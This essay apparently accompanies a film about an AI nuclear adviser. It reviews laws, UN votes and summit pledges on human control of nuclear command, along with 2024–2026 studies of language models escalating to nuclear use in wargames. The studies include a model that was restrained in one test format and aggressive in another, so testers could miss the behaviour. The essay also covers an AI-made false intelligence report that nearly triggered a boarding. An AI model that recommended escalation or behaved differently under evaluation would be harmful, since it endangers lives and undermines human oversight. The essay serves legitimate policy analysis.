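On 1 May 2023, eleven weeks before the film's release, four senators led by Edward Markey introduced the U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023). It would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system "not subject to meaningful human control". The ban would also have covered systems that select nuclear targets, according to AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), but not systems that advise on alert levels or conventional moves. The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee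 the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) lists no further action, and the bill is now defunct.

The bill's sponsors wanted to write existing policy into law. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, Executive Gov reported. This promise is broader than the bill because it covers informing the president, which is what an advisory system does. But a human in the loop only has to approve, and TLDR's operators approve almost everything. The policy might have forbidden the 24-second exchange, in which nobody approved anything, but it would have permitted the move to DEFCON 2. The president can also change the policy without asking Congress.

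In September 2024, a summit in Seoul on military AI, attended by nearly 100 countries, adopted a "Blueprint for Action". Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes the blueprint's call to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" that bear on nuclear weapons, wording broad enough to include advice. The blueprint was not legally binding, and China did not sign it.

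China did accept a narrower statement two months later. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in The Star's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The official Chinese summary echoed the point, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The statement is political, has no legal force or means of verification, and covers only the decision to use the weapons. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country had been about to hand its weapons over to AI and called the principle "a good place to start".

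In December 2024 Congress put a related principle into the annual defence authorisation act. Section 1638, which AGORA reproduces, makes it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include checking orders from command authorities and requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Although the clause is law, it states a policy and does not prohibit anything. It protects the steps between the president's decision and the use of the weapon, but largely does not address the advice that leads to the decision. Encode, an advocacy group that says it helped develop the clause, writes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. Encode also calls it the first American policy on AI in nuclear command,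 which overlooks the 2022 review.

A later Senate bill, S.4113, would be stricter on the same point. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, it would forbid the Defense Department to use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, while urging the department to adopt AI "aggressively" elsewhere.

### The vote at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly was the first to address the whole command system. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico drafted a resolution on the subject, dated 16 October 2025 (United Nations, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December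 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*).

In its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demands "human control and oversight" of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The demand covers advisory software like TLDR, and the preamble lists several of the film's themes, including shorter response times, intrusion, automation bias and misleading outputs. But the resolution is not legally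 binding, and it does not define control or oversight.

No nuclear-armed state voted for it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other six voted against. Researchers at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarised the reasons:

| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | The text left out AI's potential benefits for NC3 |
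| Russia | Against | The nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear states' reasons |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text ignored nuclear risks from AI outside NC3, and differences in how states run their systems and what they disclose |

These states were not defending machine control of launches. The Assembly's preamble noted the Chinese-American statement of 2024 and a promise by France and Britain to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", so France and Britain voted against a text that cited their own policy with approval. The Western objection has some substance, because the preamble describes AI's dangers to nuclear command at length and mentions benefits only for disarmament. A government that expects AI to catch false alarms could reasonably want the text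 to acknowledge that, though it could also have abstained, as China did.

The United States was moving away from international rules on military AI more generally. It opposed a companion resolution on the subject that day, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. According to Klare, its delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology.

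### The summits of 2026

Washington and Beijing made more progress with each other. During Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Both steps come close to FLI's request for better hotlines, though neither restricts any AI system. The officials in the backstory had no such channel. However, agreeing to sign a memorandum does not yet create a working line, and a line would help only if officials answered it and the other side believed them.

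Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent added that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

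The first sentence extends to conventional war and seems to include every decision in which AI takes part, which would make it broader than anything the two countries had agreed before. The second covers only the start of a major operation. A 24-second exchange of alerts and counter-alerts would break the first commitment but perhaps not the second. Both require only that a human be "involved", a weaker standard than the "human control" of 2024 and one that every operator who clicks to accept TLDR's advice meets.

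According to Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the agreement will work, so it is unclear which version the leaders meant. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published before the summit, called for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards". One such safeguard might be a rule that no software may change the alert level of nuclear forces by itself. Each government could adopt that rule on its own, but neither could easily verify that the other had done so.

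On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They warned about AI in both early warning and command, so their appeal covers the advisory systems that the 2024 bilateral statement left out. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

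## 2024 to 2026: testing the film's account of escalation

The film relies on the claims that AI advisers push crises toward escalation and that people follow their advice. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly tested the first claim, mostly on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They have studied the second less in military settings, although the US military provided a real case in spring 2026.

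### Crises played by language models

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early experiment that later studies build on. In each simulation, one language model played eight fictional nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. According to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual fine-tuning on human feedback.

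In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that escalated them by up to three steps, and the opponent saw only the result.

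At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76% of games. GPT-5.2's game against itself was the only one in which neither side used nuclear weapons.

| Share of each model's games in which it reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts, posturing or demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 93% |
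| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The bottom row overstates how far GPT-5.2 chose to escalate. It reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule raised a lesser move. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. None of the models used any of the eight concession options, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Threats didn't usually calm things down either, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

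GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it was restrained and lost every time to the other models, so a tester who saw only those games would have judged it safe. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of its matches. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns, then on the 19th chose a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The game's accident rule turned that campaign into all-out war.

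Payne's deadlines differ somewhat from the time pressure in the film, where TLDR's operators have seconds to think. The deadlines only fixed the turn on which a losing position would become final, and the models had as much time to reason as before. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

The first row of the table is more relevant to the film than the second, because TLDR raises alert levels but never recommends a nuclear strike. At least one side made moves of that kind in every one of Payne's games. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be "misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning", and it de-escalated. The quotation is also a fair description of the 24-second exchange in the film's backstory. In another game, Claude identified a dangerous spiral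 but still launched a large nuclear campaign.

The rules explain some of this aggression. Whichever side took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. The models also received descriptions of their leaders, one of whom worried about looking weak while the other had a high tolerance for risk. The results therefore show that models will escalate when escalation is rewarded, but they are a poor guide to how often a model would recommend it in a real crisis. Payne also did not have people play the same games. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national-security experts, using a US–China scenario that had no nuclear options. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers.

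### Asking for a recommendation instead

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action for a named country, which is closer to TLDR's role than playing a president. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

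Part of the difference from Payne's results comes from what each study counted. Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns for each of two players, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If two models each chose nuclear use on 2% of their turns, and every turn were independent, nearly half of games that long would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from Payne's scoring and from hostility that built up over many turns.

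Inconsistency is the more worrying result for an adviser. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options. Models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the escalation questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once, as TLDR's operators do in the film, would not know that asking again might produce a different recommendation.

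Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%), though some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual doctrines. For three of the eight models, the rate rose by four to eight percentage points when added sentences described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike.

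*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language of the prompt can change a model's advice. Nine models advised a fictional state that could destroy a defenceless rival without any risk of retaliation. When the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. GPT-5.2 recommended it almost every time in every language. Because the scenario guaranteed victory if the state launched, these rates are weak evidence about real crises. But they suggest that a government that tests an AI adviser in one language could be surprised by its advice in another. The study tested four languages, which did not include Chinese.

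### Turning escalation down

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm over such results is premature. They reran a version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tried changes that any user could make. Lowering the "temperature" (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) from 1 to nearly 0 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

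They tested one model from one neutral starting point, with ten runs for each change, and tension still rose over the 14 days in every version. Their game did not measure whether the nations achieved anything, so it cannot show whether the calmer advice was any good. Payne's GPT-5.2 results are another reason for caution, because the model was restrained in one kind of game but not in another.

Still, I think the basic point holds, since fewer than 50 words of instruction made a large difference.

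The same point weakens the reassurance, because whoever writes the instructions can increase escalation as easily as reduce it. In the backstory, TLDR's designers programmed it to over-react.

None of these experiments reproduces TLDR. The models played leaders or picked from a menu, and no human decided whether to act on their choices. TLDR's engineers also trained it for its job, while the models in these studies learned mainly from general text. Jensen and colleagues gave the models no option to raise an alert level, ask for more information or send a private message to the other side. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the film's, that an AI adviser's tendency to recommend escalation varies with the model, the wording and the incentives, and that testers can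 easily miss it.

### Do people defer?

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured automation bias in 80 students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator. When an automated aid failed to flag an event, students using it caught the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed that it was wrong.

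In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a national security task, identifying aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If officers behave the same way, a short training course could make them worse at supervising AI than no course. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and an officer who might start a war has much stronger reasons to check the AI's advice.

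Reports from real wars are less controlled but involve soldiers. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine on Lavender, an AI system that identified people as targets. According to that reporting, Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

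### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed on CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the report was false and that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI.

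Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) summarises CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had made it and called off the operation.

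This account rests on four anonymous sources, and the two commands that journalists approached did not comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying. Keating adds that it is unclear how officials found the mistake, which would be the most useful detail for preventing another. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to the case.

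One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which may be an overstatement. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. That faulty intelligence did not involve AI, and it led to a diplomatic row. An armed boarding would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, but China would still have had many choices short of war.

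Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. The term fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted what the chatbot produced. It fits the officers higher up less well, because they trusted a report that looked like any other and apparently did not know at first that AI was involved. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming expert at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

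The film's officers at least know that the advice comes from TLDR. In other respects the ship incident was much milder. It happened outside NC3, no Chinese system was reacting to the American one, and the people involved had time to look again. They did, and they stopped the operation. The incident supports the film's claim that a machine's error can pass through a chain of people who each have the authority to stop it, but it also shows that one of them may stop it.

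### Where the critics place the danger

An article on the website AI Frontiers argues that using nuclear weapons will remain a political decision made by humans. This is a good answer to the fear that software will launch missiles by itself, but in the film people order both launches. A political decision also depends on what leaders believe has happened, and they can be wrong. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship did so because they believed it carried a cargo that did not exist.

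Paul Scharre, the critic of *Slaughterbots*, and his co-author Michael Depp see opportunities as well as risks in using AI in nuclear command. Elbaum and Panter's results give this view some support, since they suggest that users can make a system more cautious with very little effort. But some participants in SIPRI's workshop raised the problem that officers check a system less when it is usually right. A government would need to test the officers and the software together to know whether the benefit outweighed this problem.

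Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries most about false confidence spread by the systems around NC3. The ship incident fits his argument better than it fits the film, because the chatbot was used for ordinary intelligence work and no rule about nuclear command would have covered it. But his argument is harder to turn into policy, because almost any intelligence system could influence a nuclear decision in a crisis, and a government cannot treat all of them as nuclear equipment. It could more easily require analysts to label AI-generated material, which would have warned the officers reading the report on the ship.

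### How far integration has gone

Specialists disagree about how much AI is already used in nuclear command. Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that integration was a lower priority. In September the Nuclear Threat Initiative described it as under way. Both could be right if Scharre and Depp meant that nuclear command is adopting AI more slowly than the rest of the military, and the Initiative meant that the work has started. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to settle the matter.

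American commanders have been open about their interest in AI. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, said that AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions itself. According to Jensen and colleagues, all the nuclear-armed states but Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use.

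The US military is adopting AI much faster outside NC3. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to "unleash experimentation" and give AI tools to three million personnel, according to Raw Story. Keating reports that by the autumn Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI, and that the Maven system, which helps commanders choose targets, was so widely used that it was known as the Pentagon's "everything app". In a nuclear crisis, a president would draw on intelligence from this wider military, whatever software Strategic Command used.
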